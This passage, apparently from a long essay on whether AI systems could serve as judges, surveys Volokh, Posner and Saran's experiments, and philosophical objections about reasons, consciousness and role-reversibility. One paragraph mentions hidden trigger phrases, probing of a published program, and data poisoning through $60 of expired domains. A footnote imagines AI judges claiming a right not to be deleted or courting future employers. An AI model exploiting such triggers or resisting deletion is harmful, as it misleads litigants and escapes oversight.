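Volokh concedes more on legitimacy. He says AI judges would generally need a constitutional amendment, and that a change this large should have more than bare majority support. McCarthy's question about what judges know left out their authority, which an amendment would give the machine. Volokh also accepts that if the public refuses to regard AI judges as legitimate, that may be reason enough to reject them, even if the refusal is irrational. He expects such resistance to fade, as it did with in vitro fertilisation, which 26% of Americans approved of in a 1969 poll and 60% in 1978. For the most divisive questions, such as abortion, he would allow an all-human council to review the AI supreme court's decisions. He offers this to people who would want a human decision however good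 the machine's was, though it doesn't follow from his principle that only the output counts.

Volokh worries most about security. Someone who bribes a judge corrupts one courtroom, but one program might decide every case in a jurisdiction, so a hidden way to control it would be worth far more. A program might also have a glitch that makes it rule for whoever uses a particular phrase. Volokh suggests auditing the code, having several independently written programs vote on factual questions, and rerunning the contest every three years or so. Publishing the program would let campaigners test it for racial bias, but it would also let a rich litigant try thousands of versions of an argument to find the one that wins. He doesn't resolve that conflict. A speaker quoted in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* described research by Google scientists in which spending $60 on expired web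 domains was enough to plant a false fact in a language model's output.

On Volokh's view, what goes on in a judge's mind matters only if it affects the rulings, so giving the machine a mind would not strengthen his case for appointing it. It could also create a new problem. In a footnote, he imagines AI judges so sophisticated that people come to think they have rights, such as a right not to be deleted or a right to compete for interesting jobs. An AI judge that could compete for other jobs might try to please a future employer.

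### Posner and Saran's experiments

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago Law School compared AI with real judges by looking at how it decided cases, rather than by asking a panel whether its opinions were persuasive. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn. The appeal came in four versions, which portrayed the defendant either sympathetically or unsympathetically and had the lower court's decision either agree with precedent or go against it. Comparing decisions across the versions shows whether they depend on precedent and whether they depend on the portrayal of the defendant, a factor outside the legal rules.

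Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the reverse was true of the judges. Law students who had taken part in the earlier research decided much as GPT-4o did. Tech.co's *Study*, a news report on the experiment, says that GPT followed precedent in over 90% of cases and the students in 85%, while sympathy swayed the judges 65% of the time. The judges' figure measures something different, so we can't compare it directly with the other two. The sample was also small. If the organisers spread 31 judges evenly over four versions, about eight judges decided each one, which is enough to detect a large effect but not to measure it precisely.

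Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge, as they describe in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*. In one attempt they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and in another they told it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The paper's summary, which Anthropic's Claude drafted and the two men lightly edited, suggests that this formalism, or strict adherence to legal rules, is deeply embedded in the model's architecture. The failed prompts can't establish that, because Posner and Saran tried only instructions, and developers might be able to train a model with the same architecture to give sympathy some weight.

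In a later paper, "Silicon Formalism", they tested a newer model, GPT-5, and 61 federal judges. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, the case concerned a passenger injured in a car accident while a friend was driving. The question was which jurisdiction's law applied, the same kind of preliminary question that D'Amato had wanted to give to computers in 1977. The experimenters varied how sympathetic the parties were, where the accident happened, and whether the governing law was a rule or a looser standard. GPT-5 was right every time and the judges 52% of the time.

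The judges' score is low enough to raise the question of what counted as a mistake. A rule that always applies the law of the place where the accident happened has a right answer, but judges can disagree about which state is more closely connected with a dispute. An experimenter who marks an answer to that question wrong may only be disagreeing with the judge. Posner described the judges' results as inconsistent in an April 2026 lecture, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, which says that the judges "occasionally" made factual or legal errors. Occasional errors would not lower a score to 52%, so many of the answers marked wrong may have been judgement calls. It is still striking that GPT-5 always gave the answer that the experimenters thought the law required.

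### How far AI has climbed Volokh's ladder

Other evidence suggests that AI has passed some of Volokh's early stages. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026) reports that an AI-based law firm won in court in June 2026, a year after the solicitors' regulator approved it. In a review described in techyes' *Ai judges arbitration*, Daniel Ho and Helena Lyng-Olsen found that some judges and their staff already use language models to put the events of a case in order or to search video exhibits. Posner, who doubts that AI will replace judges, said in his lecture that its opinions are polished and can be hard to tell from human ones. Volokh's test requires more, because a panel could mistake an AI's opinion for a judge's and still disagree with it.

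Whether AI decides well is harder to measure when the law or the evidence is uncertain. Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 to forecast every case argued in the US Supreme Court's 2025 term. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, though the usual measures overstated their performance. Forecasting is also a different skill from judging, because a perfect forecaster would repeat all of the Court's mistakes.

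A mock trial shows the same difficulty with facts. UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok served as jurors in a case that depended on whether a teenager had taken part in a crime or had merely been present. They acquitted because they found too little proof of shared intent. The judge in the real case had convicted quickly, and an appeal court had upheld the conviction. Either the AI jurors were more careful about reasonable doubt than the judge or they missed something the judge saw, and nobody can tell which without knowing what the teenager intended. Volokh would therefore test fact-finding only on cases where the organisers know the truth.

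AI's errors can be serious. Lawfare describes frontier models that produce high-quality legal work alongside "confident and consequential errors". *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) records that a tracker kept by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 suspected and confirmed UK cases of invented citations and similar errors in October 2026. The total doesn't measure how often AI makes things up, because it would rise as more people used AI in court even if each answer became more reliable.

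The lawyers Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that language models are "not yet fit for use in judicial chambers". The word "yet" makes this an objection to the models' current performance. They are responding to scholars and judges who have asked the models to interpret contracts and statutes, and sometimes to decide whole cases.

Smith, Howard and Edezhath relate AI's technical limits to due process, the guarantee of fair legal procedure. According to the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, their analysis applies to both current and future tools, including any automated workflow that uses a language model of the usual kind, which writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next. If all such models have these limits, newer versions will have them too. A different kind of machine might not, so even this objection could disappear.

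Posner said in his lecture that AI systems produce plausible legal arguments, but that it is not clear whether those arguments led to the decision. This matters for due process, because a losing party who appeals against the stated reasons may be challenging arguments that did not affect the result. Volokh fairly replies that human judges also rationalise. This shows that the problem is not unique to machines, but it does not help the losing party.

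### Would AI judges be fairer?

Zoe McCallum, who practises media and public law at Matrix in London, made the case for AI judges in a debate speech published in November 2026. The speech is partly a joke. Its byline credits Claude, and it has a note that the views are not necessarily either author's own. McCallum argues that human judges are biased and AI can be less so. She cites a study in which judges granted parole far more often just after lunch, and official figures showing that 1.6% of judges are Black, up from 1.4% ten years earlier. She says developers could train an AI on any perspective, and it would draw on every reported case, which should make it more consistent. It would also be fast. About 80,000 cases were waiting in the Crown Court at the end of 2025, and some defendants and complainants wait three to five years for a trial.

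Her notes are more cautious than the speech. In them, she acknowledges that other researchers dispute the parole study. In the speech, she says the rate of progress in AI reasoning has doubled about every four months since 2019. According to her note, the length of task that AI can complete doubled every seven months over the whole period, and every four months only in the last few years. Her figures on diversity describe who the judges are, but do not show that they decide unfairly.

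Volokh's better argument for the fairness of AI is that we can test it. An examiner can give a program the same case twice, changing only the defendant's race and clearing the first version from its memory before it decides the second. Nobody can do that with a human judge. If the rulings differ, engineers can try to correct the program for every future defendant. But a bias the tests miss could also affect every future defendant, whereas human prejudices vary from judge to judge.

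Courts have some experience of this with the risk-assessment tools that US judges consult about bail, sentencing and parole. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on these tools and reports mixed results when they are compared with people. One common measure is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who goes on to offend or miss court than to one who doesn't. Guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. Studies of six tools used before trial found values between 0.64 and 0.73. Judges can consider things missing from the data, such as remorse, but fatigue or a defendant's manner can mislead them. They often override the tools, which have had at most modest effects on their decisions.

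Most of these tools use older statistical methods, so the findings don't show how well a modern language model would do, but they do show that leaving out a characteristic is not enough to make a decision fair. The tools do not use race, but they use age, and in American criminal data Black defendants tend to be younger than white ones. Ignoring sex can also be unfair, because a tool that treats women like men may overestimate their risk of reoffending. Coan and Surden (2025) write that legal formalists since at least Jeremy Bentham have dreamed of limiting or eliminating the subjectivity of human judges, and they compare the "seeming neutrality" of AI legal analysis to that ambition.

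### Is it a fault in a judge to ignore sympathy?

GPT-4o came close to achieving that ambition when it ignored the portrayal of the defendant, but it is unclear whether that made it a better or worse judge. Posner and Saran write that the answer may depend less on AI's progress than on questions about the nature of law that scholars have not settled in centuries. A *Washington Post* column, excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, says that the result highlights either the fallibility of human judges or their superior wisdom, and that the two may be the same.

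The first argument for ignoring sympathy is that US federal judges swear to administer justice "without respect to persons". Sympathy also hurts some defendants. If judges are more willing to overturn a conviction when they like the defendant, they are more willing to uphold one when they don't, even though the law is the same. This seems especially wrong in an appeal against conviction, where the question is whether the lower court applied the law properly. Sentencing is different, because the law often requires judges to consider a defendant's circumstances. An AI that ignored them would then be breaking the rules, whether or not judges should show mercy.

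Posner leans the other way. Law students were as strict as the AI, so he asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" The idea is that experience teaches judges when following a rule to the letter would be unjust. But judges may be better than students overall without being better in every respect, and years on the bench might just make people more willing to trust their own reactions. Showing that the judges were being wise would require evidence that they departed from precedent where it worked badly. The experiment could not provide that evidence because it varied how likeable the defendant was, not how just the precedent was, so a wise judge and a merely partial one could have produced the same results.

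Volokh's contest doesn't settle the matter either. He says it can select for whatever we want, so somebody has to decide what that is before the contest begins. A panel told to reward fidelity to precedent would probably pass GPT-4o, while a panel told to reward compassion might fail it. Posner also says that judges justify their decisions differently from how they reach them. Retired judges who read only the written opinions might therefore prefer the strict program, giving the public AI judges that decide cases the way human judges say they do, even though the retired judges would have ruled for the sympathetic defendant themselves.

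Applying the first test to an AI judge therefore requires deciding whether a perfect judge would respond to sympathy. That is a choice of values, the kind Moor wanted to keep for humans. The choice doesn't depend on whether the AI has a mind, since a conscious AI might be as strict as GPT-4o, and developers might train an unconscious one to give weight to hardship.

Posner has a further reason for keeping human judges, which applies when the arguments are evenly balanced. In his lecture he compared deciding such a case to tossing a coin, and said he wanted a person to do it so that people could argue about the result. A better AI would not meet this objection, because neither result is a mistake. He may mean that we can hold a human to account for the choice, in which case an AI that could answer for its decisions might do as well. Or he may mean that arguments about the law belong to the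 people who live under it, and then it would make no difference how good the AI was or whether it had a mind.

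## Robot judges that decide correctly without understanding or consciousness

Volokh's contest scores only what a judge writes, not how the judge reached the result. Other legal scholars think the way a machine reaches its results disqualifies it from judging, though they differ on what it lacks. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that an AI judge could match a good human judge word for word and still not give valid legal decisions, because it would arrive at them by correlation. Joshua Davis, a law professor and practising attorney, argues that judges have to choose ends as well as means, and he doubts that anything without a conscious point of view can do so. Ian Kerr and Carissima Mathen, two Canadian legal scholars, doubt that a machine can accept the law as a standard.

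### The Martian and the syntax monster

The "John Robots" of Ebrahimi Afrouzi's title stands for the AI judge and is a pun on John Roberts, the Chief Justice of the United States. The other two characters show what is wrong with such a judge. Thurgood Martian, named after Justice Thurgood Marshall, is based on a thought experiment by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict the closing figure of the Dow Jones days ahead, though they saw only particles and not brokers or bids. Ebrahimi Afrouzi's Martian is a judge in a universe where physical laws determine everything. It works out where the ink would have landed on the page if a human judge had decided the case, and issues that page as its ruling. The syntax monster instead uses the parties' briefs and the statistical patterns in existing documents to predict the words the human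 judge would have written. Ebrahimi Afrouzi stipulates that both creatures always get every word right.

Suppose Tom is ordered to pay Chris ten shillings and asks why. The Martian could explain its decision only by describing particles and forces, and the monster only by describing how often strings of letters occur in certain documents. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably chuckle and leave, since neither answer tries to justify the demand. Social scientists also explain human rulings without justifying them, for instance when they say that a judge was harsh because she had missed lunch, but Tom is asking why he ought to pay. The complaint would not apply to an economist's market forecast, which rests on correlations anyway. Nor would it apply if a newspaper editor printed the monster's prediction of what a literary critic was about to write, because readers don't need a review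 to have a particular basis.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi extends his argument from the monster to AI by assuming that any AI descended from today's data-driven technology will produce its decisions from statistical correlations, perhaps with some causal inference, however accurate it becomes. He thinks that such an AI decides cases only in a metaphorical sense; it predicts what people would regard as the right decision. He argues that a decision is undesirable if it rests on no norm at all, such as a rule, a precedent or a legal value. Human decisions can easily rest in part on a norm, and often do. Since AI decisions never will, he concludes that they are undesirable in a way that human decisions need not be.

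Ebrahimi Afrouzi says that most legal systems impose this requirement, as when appeal courts send cases back because of faulty reasoning, and that they are right to, though he does not claim that law without it is inconceivable. In many disputes the law does not determine one correct answer in advance, so the losing party has to accept the result because a defensible process produced it. He thinks we can defend a process that decides by reasons, but not one that decides by correlation and adds a justification afterwards. This is his main reply to Volokh, who thinks persuasive published reasons are enough.

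Ebrahimi Afrouzi's objection applies even if the machine fully understands its judgements, and even if it is conscious. The word "syntax" in the paper's title may suggest the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room argument, but Ebrahimi Afrouzi calls that argument irrelevant to his own. In it, someone who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by looking up the shapes in an English rulebook, and Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. A human case shows how a judgement could be faulty even when whoever issues it understands it. A clerk who had watched a judge for twenty years might predict her next ruling perfectly and understand every word of it. If the clerk issued the ruling because of the prediction, it would still rest on the judge's habits and not on the law.

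On this account, the machine lacks the ability to decide something because a rule or a reason supports it. That ability is part of moral agency, so the objection depends on the machine's mind, though not on whether it feels or comprehends anything. The objection would not apply to an AI that could decide for reasons. Ebrahimi Afrouzi can say that no AI will ever do so only because he excludes other kinds of machine from the discussion. He sets aside an AGI with a mind of its own as science fiction, and compares talking about an artificial judge with real reasons to talking about "omnipotent magical creatures".

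### Do human judges do any better?

Volokh and others reply that human judges also work out their reasons after deciding. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that if this were true of all human decisions, it would discredit courts in general without supporting the use of machines. He also denies that it is true of all of them. Judges may get close cases wrong for reasons they are unaware of, but experience shows that people can tell much better outcomes from much worse ones. He also rejects the claim that a judge's reasoning is "really" just neurons firing, as the machine's is just statistics. He compares neurons to the current in a computer's circuits, and places the computer's statistical processing at a higher level, the same level as conscious reasoning in humans.

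Ebrahimi Afrouzi avoids the charge of idealising human judges by asking very little of them. A judge who finds for Chris "because there is a rule" meets his standard, even if the rule is corrupt and the judge applies it mechanically. He says even a tyrant's whim would meet it. But the lower the standard, the harder it is to see what Tom loses when a judge fails to meet it. A judge who ruled against Tom out of dislike, with a vaguely relevant precedent in mind, would pass. If this is all the requirement secures, a much faster or fairer court may be worth more. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that courts are slow because governments underfund them, so nobody has to choose between backlogs and AI judges. Yet he also says the hard question is how much we value having real reasons behind a decision, which suggests he thinks that value can be weighed against other benefits.

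Juries are harder for his argument to handle because they give no reasons for their verdicts, and twelve jurors may vote the same way for twelve different reasons. He calls this objection powerful and is not sure he can answer it. He suggests in one reply that juries decide questions of fact, for which correlations are a perfectly good basis. But then an AI juror would be no more defective than an AI economist, and he accepts that this might not be a terrible outcome. If none of his replies works, he would limit his argument to trials without juries.

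### What computer-checked proofs change

AI systems in 2026 write proofs of theorems that nobody had proved before, and a separate program can check that each step follows from earlier ones. Such a system is hard to describe as predicting what a human would have written, since no human had written the proof. If Ebrahimi Afrouzi replied that it predicts what mathematicians or the checking program will accept, then a student who tries to write a proof the teacher will accept is predicting too, and we can't use prediction to distinguish machines from people.

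The proofs do not refute him, because a proof is valid however its author found it, even in a dream, and he has already granted that the machine's output may be flawless. In this respect mathematics is more like the market forecast than the judgement against Tom. But the proofs do cast doubt on his inference from how engineers build an AI to what its decisions rest on. He can stipulate that the syntax monster only correlates, because it is his thought experiment, but he has to show that the same is true of real systems. A model trained on correlations may do more than correlate, just as a judge who learned the law by imitating other lawyers may no longer be imitating them. To find a long proof, a system has to keep track of what follows from what and abandon lines of argument that fail. If a statistical process can do that with axioms, it might do something similar with a statute.

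One way to investigate is to change the law and see whether the ruling changes. Posner and Saran did this in their war crimes appeal, and GPT-4o's rulings changed with the precedent. By Ebrahimi Afrouzi's low standard, a norm seems to have been part of the basis for its decisions. He could reply that the monster's rulings would change too, because it would have different words in front of it. That is fair, so no experiment of this kind can settle the matter. But he then has to explain what basing a decision on a precedent requires beyond depending on it in the right way. Perhaps the judge must also accept the precedent as binding.

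### Kerr and Mathen's robot Chief Justice

Kerr and Mathen (2014), in *Chief Justice John Roberts is a Robot*, had already made this kind of acceptance a condition of judging. In their story, kidnappers badly injure the Chief Justice, and surgeons operating on him in London discover that he is a machine. The robot had graduated from Harvard Law School in 1979 and later written landmark decisions, and its manufacturer had never interfered with its moral or legal development. Kerr (2019), in *Chief Justice John Roberts Is a Robot*, adds that its makers had programmed it to believe it was human. Readers have to decide whether its time on the Court was legitimate, and they can't rely on its performance to answer because nobody had noticed anything wrong with its work.

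Kerr and Mathen draw their idea of acceptance from H. L. A. Hart, a leading proponent of legal positivism, the view that the existence of law depends on social facts and not on its moral merit. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart distinguished an external from an internal point of view. An external observer who watched a road junction for long enough would learn that cars usually stop when the light turns red, and could treat the light as a sign that they will stop, as clouds are a sign of rain. Drivers, who take the internal point of view, treat the light as a reason to stop and a ground for criticising anyone who doesn't. The Martian and the syntax monster are perfect external observers. Kerr and Mathen think that an AI might be able to do everything a judge does and still be unfit for the office because it could not adopt the internal point of view.

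Whether this objection rests on consciousness depends on what it means to accept a rule. Hart thought that people could accept rules without moral conviction, out of habit, self-interest or a wish to do as others do. If accepting a rule means guiding one's decisions by it, criticising departures from it and correcting one's own, a machine might accept the law without experiencing anything. If it means feeling bound by the rule, the machine would have to be conscious. But that requirement seems too demanding, because some human judges may have stopped feeling bound long ago, and we would still consider them judges if they applied the law conscientiously.

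Kerr and Mathen think the best constitutional argument against an AI judge comes from the oath of office. In their view, a robot programmed to believe that it is human cannot have the moral intent that turns words into a promise. Part of this difficulty arises only because their imagined robot is mistaken about what it is. A robot that knew it was a machine would still have to be capable of committing itself. They also argue that justifying a decision is a moral exercise that requires the judge to belong to the community. This argument could hold even if the robot had a complete mind. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that colonial judges ruled over communities they did not belong to. The example shows that outsiders can judge, but it is a poor argument for letting them. He also thinks it is not clear that an AI judge would be an outsider.

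The discussant at the first presentation of Kerr and Mathen's paper, writing in *John Roberts* (2014), took them to argue that robots cannot be judges even if they fool everyone. Their abstract is more cautious. They write that an AI "may not be able" to follow rules, and they are sceptical about its ability to justify decisions.

### Davis on choosing ends

In *Artificial Wisdom?*, Davis (2019) makes the fullest case that a judge has to be conscious. Davis assumes that AI will become far better than people at describing, predicting and persuading, but argues that it may still be incapable of moral judgement. Moral judgement requires a first-person perspective, the point of view of a conscious subject, which AI may be unable to attain, and judges sometimes have to make moral judgements. Davis presents this as only the beginning of an argument.

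His claim that judges need moral judgement is the easiest to accept, because he shows that legal philosophers who agree on little else agree on it. Ronald Dworkin thought that judges must first ask which readings of the law fit the existing statutes and cases, and then which of those is morally most attractive. Joseph Raz and Scott Shapiro deny that morality is part of the law's content. But they accept that judges may have to use it to apply the law, for instance when deciding whether a contract is unconscionable, or to make new law when existing law gives no answer. Raz compares this to a British court applying Polish law, which does not make Polish law part of British law.

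Davis thinks moral judgement needs a point of view because it involves choosing ends. A machine that is given a goal can find the means and set itself intermediate goals, but facts alone may not determine what the final goal should be. Davis considers three ways to supply a machine with morals. Programmers could write in general principles, give it examples of right and wrong decisions and let it find the pattern, or have it adjust the principles and the examples to each other, a method the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. In every case people have to provide the principles or examples, and they would have to provide more whenever circumstances changed, values shifted or someone found a mistake. Davis adds that this does not make morality a matter of opinion, because there may be true answers that only a conscious being can see.

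*Of Robolawyers and Robojudges* (Davis, 2022) applies the distinction to the legal profession. Davis predicts that AI will make progress at abduction, which he loosely calls common sense, but not at forming objectives. He concludes that we might welcome robot lawyers but should resist robot judges. The contrast makes sense if a lawyer takes the objective from a client, while a judge sometimes has to decide what the law's objective should be. Moor wanted humans to keep the choice of basic values because nobody could check a computer's choice, whereas Davis doubts that a computer could make one.

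Much of Davis's objection to robot judges is about performance. A machine that missed a change in moral standards, or preserved an old mistake, would decide cases badly. *Robojudges* asks whether we could give AI conscious experiences similar enough to ours for it to make "reliable" judgements. If consciousness matters because it makes judgements reliable, then a machine that was reliable without it would meet the objection. Davis could reply that no such machine is possible, so a perfect AI judge would have to be conscious. That would be a prediction, and he quotes Searle's warning that when somebody names a task computers cannot do, somebody else is tempted to write a program that does it. Davis's one argument that does not depend on reliability is that people who impose the law must themselves be subject to it as moral agents. *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections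 to AI Judges* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2023) disputes a version of that requirement.

Davis's case is weakest where he argues that AI cannot have a first-person perspective. He says that science has not explained consciousness, free will or the sense of being a single self, but seems able to explain everything computers do. Neuroscientists also describe the brain in physical terms, though, and people are still conscious, so a physical account of computers does not show that they lack experience. Davis nearly concedes this when he acknowledges that nobody knows which physical states give rise to a mind, and that computers may someday have experiences. His discussion supports only the conclusion that we have no good reason yet to think they do now.

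### Judges who mostly apply settled law

Many cases can be decided without choosing ends. Hart distinguished the settled core of a rule from its "penumbra" of doubtful cases. A rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers an ordinary car, but may or may not cover a toy one. On Davis's argument, a machine with no point of view could fine the driver of the car. Ebrahimi Afrouzi reads Davis's *Law Without Mind* (2018) as holding that AI judges would be as fit for the job as human ones if interpreting the law were only a matter of describing it.

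In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2026) imagines a country run this way. In 2030 a new democratic republic leaves lawmaking to human legislators and has a state language model, "Judge.AI", apply the laws to the facts. The model can also tell people whether something they plan to do is legal. Kieffaber argues that textualists, who want judges to follow the enacted words, must welcome such machines or admit that they aren't textualists. Davis's objection would have little force in this republic as long as the legislators had supplied all the ends. But if they banned "unreasonable" noise, the machine would have to make the kind of judgement that Davis thinks it can't.

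Ebrahimi Afrouzi would reject the machine even for the car in the park. He says that AI cannot follow a rule mechanically, because it only predicts that a human judge would follow it. He therefore also objects to the automated payment orders that courts in many places already issue, and he thinks lawyers have every reason to challenge them. But he makes an exception for devices such as traffic lights and breathalysers, which he says make no demands of their own. The law demands that we stop when the light is red, and the light merely features in that demand. A legislature could try to use the same exception for AI by enacting that a debtor must pay whatever sum an approved program calculates from the contract and the payment record. The demand would then come from the statute, and the program would seem to do no more than the breathalyser does. He could insist that measuring alcohol is a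 factual matter while deciding what someone owes is a normative one, but in the simplest cases what someone owes is a matter of arithmetic.

Davis raises a different difficulty, that somebody has to decide which cases are settled. He warns that judgements about what fits the law are not separate from judgements about what justifies it. A judge who follows a statute's plain words rather than its purpose has already made a choice about values. If an ambulance drives into the park to reach someone who has collapsed, the words of the rule cover it, and a judge has to think about the rule's purpose to see that there might be a problem. D'Amato's plan to have a higher court review the closest cases would not catch every problem of this kind, because precedents can agree with one another and still be unjust. If Davis is right, a court that gave its routine work to AI would need to let parties argue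 to a human that their case was not routine.

### What researchers think about AI consciousness

Davis wrote his 2019 essay before chatbots could talk fluently about their inner lives. By 2025 and 2026, few researchers claimed that existing systems were conscious, and the dispute was more about whether any computer could be and how anyone would find out. Boyle (2024), in *The Line*, says flatly that chatbots are not conscious but asks what will happen when claims of AI consciousness become more credible.

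The main disagreement is over whether the right kind of information processing would be enough for consciousness. In a 2023 report, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues adopted the working assumption that it would, and listed features that scientific theories associate with consciousness. They found no strong candidate among the AI systems of the time, but also no obvious technical obstacle to building one. The neuroscientist Anil Seth rejects the assumption. In a 2025 article, he argued that consciousness probably depends on being a living organism, so AI is unlikely to become conscious on its present path. The philosopher Tom McClelland defends agnosticism because we have no deep explanation of consciousness that would tell us whether it can exist in a computer, and we may never get one.

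AI companies also differ on whether AI is conscious. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote in August 2025 that there was no evidence of conscious AI, and urged developers not to build systems that merely seem conscious. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models that treats the question as unresolved. Avery (2026) sets out Davis's objection sympathetically in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, but allows in a footnote, citing an article by the philosopher Barbara Gail Montero, that AI may already be conscious without our realising it.

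An AI system's statements about its own consciousness are weak evidence, because developers train it on human writing full of descriptions of experience and then train it further in how to talk about itself. Avery mentions Dennett's view that human consciousness may be a kind of illusion, which would make its absence in a machine less of a disqualification. He answers that people at least live inside the illusion. They treat reasons as their own and accept blame, while AI systems, in his experience, do not claim to do either. But a developer could train a system to make those claims, and litigants would know no more about its mind than before.

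### Can uncertainty alone rule out an AI judge?

Not knowing whether an AI is conscious is reason enough to keep it off the bench only if a judge ought to be conscious. Nobody knows whether an electronic calculator has some faint experience either, and nobody minds, because calculators don't need any. So uncertainty cannot replace an argument like Davis's, though it might make up for the weakest part of it. Davis would have to show only that we can't tell whether computers are conscious, rather than that they cannot be.

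When a job requires a qualification, we usually expect candidates to prove that they have it. Hospitals, for example, require surgeons to show that they are qualified before they operate. If consciousness is a qualification for judging, those who want to appoint an AI should have to show that it is conscious. The lack of proof that human judges are conscious doesn't remove this burden, because we have good evidence that they are. Each of us knows from our own experience that we are conscious, and other people have similar brains, bodies and histories. Similar behaviour is much weaker evidence in a machine that engineers have trained to behave like us.

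The objection from uncertainty passes the perfect-AI test, since we could not tell from flawless rulings whether the AI that made them felt anything. Under the second test, the objection oddly excludes even a conscious AI if it cannot prove that it is conscious, because the objection depends on our evidence about the machine's mind and not on the mind itself. If McClelland is right that we may never have that evidence, a machine that met every requirement could be permanently excluded because we did not know that it met them.

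The mere possibility that a judge must be conscious is weak grounds for permanently banning AI judges. Waiting for more human judges does known harm to everyone stuck in the backlog. We would have to weigh that harm against the chance that consciousness matters in a judge and the chance that the machine lacks it. Someone who was fairly sure of both might still let AI settle small debts between parties who agree to use it, while refusing to let it pass sentence for murder. If an AI judge might be conscious, we might also be wronging it by making it hear minor disputes all day. This worry grows as the worry that the machine lacks consciousness shrinks.

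The argument is more convincing if it concerns what litigants are entitled to know. Suppose a judge's appointment may have been invalid because of a lost document. Her rulings could be excellent, but people whose cases she had not yet heard could fairly ask for a judge whose authority was not in doubt. (Courts often uphold decisions that such a judge has already made, to protect people who relied on them.) A defendant might make the same objection to a judge that may not have a mind. But this again assumes that a judge's authority depends on having a mind, as it depends on a valid appointment. A legislature that disagreed could establish by statute that a judge does not need a mind.

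### Moral agency without consciousness

Perhaps an AI could be enough of a moral agent to judge without experiencing anything. *Commentary on John Tasioulas* (2024) sets out the opposite view, that AI decision-making has neither rational autonomy nor accountability. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) that a machine can have both in a modest sense. They say an agent must interact with its surroundings, change its own state without an outside stimulus, and change the rules governing those changes of state. It is a moral agent if it can also do good or evil. They separate accountability from responsibility, so a machine can be accountable as the source of a harm without having the intentions or feelings that would make it blameworthy. People could respond by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it.

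Carissa Véliz argues in *Moral Zombies* (2021) that algorithms cannot be moral agents. She says they function like the zombies philosophers imagine, which are physically identical to people but have no inner experience. To understand what it means to inflict pain, she argues, one must know what pain feels like. In her view, a thing that feels nothing can only have values as items on a list with numerical weights. It doesn't value anything, so it can't act for moral reasons.

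Floridi and Sanders set their standard too low to settle who may judge. An email filter that learns from its mistakes might meet it, but nobody would let the filter hear a case for that reason. Still, the kind of accountability they describe is more like a judge's than it first appears. Judges in many countries are immune from lawsuits over their rulings. When a judge gets the law wrong, the usual response is for a higher court to reverse the decision, and a judge who persistently gets it wrong may be retrained or removed. A machine that felt nothing could be treated in all these ways, but it could not deserve blame for a corrupt or cruel ruling, or regret it.

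Like Davis's argument, Véliz's is strongest for decisions about what matters and how much. A judge who has to weigh a prisoner's suffering against a victim's needs some grasp of what suffering is, and it is hard to see how a being that had never felt anything could have more than second-hand knowledge of it. Human judges rely on second-hand knowledge too, since few of them have been to prison, but they can build on their own fears and losses. Her argument applies less to a dispute over which of two deadlines governs an appeal. The judge in that case doesn't need to know what pain is like, and even has something like a list of values with weights attached, because the legislature has already ranked them.

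Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe, whom Ebrahimi Afrouzi cites, suggest asking how far to include machines in particular practices that normally assume moral agency, rather than whether machines are moral agents in general. For courts, this would mean considering separately whether an AI may calculate a debt, interpret an unclear statute or sentence someone to prison. Véliz's demand for feeling is most plausible for the prison sentence and hardest to justify for the debt. Ebrahimi Afrouzi's own objection applies equally wherever a court tells someone what he ought to do.

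## The robot juror who can never stand trial

Ebrahimi Afrouzi and Davis look for something missing in how a machine decides. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, two American law professors, object instead to the machine's position, since it could send people to prison without being at risk of prison itself. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), they argue that in a democracy anyone who judges other people should be open to judgement under the same law. This condition, which they call role-reversibility, would exclude even a machine that decided every case better than any human.

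### Self-rule and the person in the dock

They begin with the usual reason for keeping a human in the loop, which is that experienced people notice errors that machines miss, including disastrous ones. They find this plausible today but expect it to "wear thin" as the technology improves. Frank Pasquale, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend recent scholarship, says they treat the other complaints about AI's present flaws the same way. They accept them as valid for now and ask what should happen if none of them still applies. So they apply the first test and look for an objection that passes it.

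They find one in the idea of self-government. Citizens of a democracy are collectively responsible for judgement and do not wait for an oracle to rule. A judge should therefore be able to say that the ruling applies limits we have all placed on ourselves, and that somebody else happens to be answering to them this time. The losing party should be able to say that we run this process ourselves, and that somebody else happens to be the judge this time. These statements are true only if the two people could have changed places, so neither an AI judge nor a defendant in its court could honestly make them.

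Role-reversibility might also make judges more careful by reminding them that they could be on trial themselves, but a machine might be just as careful without the reminder. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson say that role-reversibility has intrinsic value even if it never makes a decision more accurate, so their argument has to rest on self-rule.

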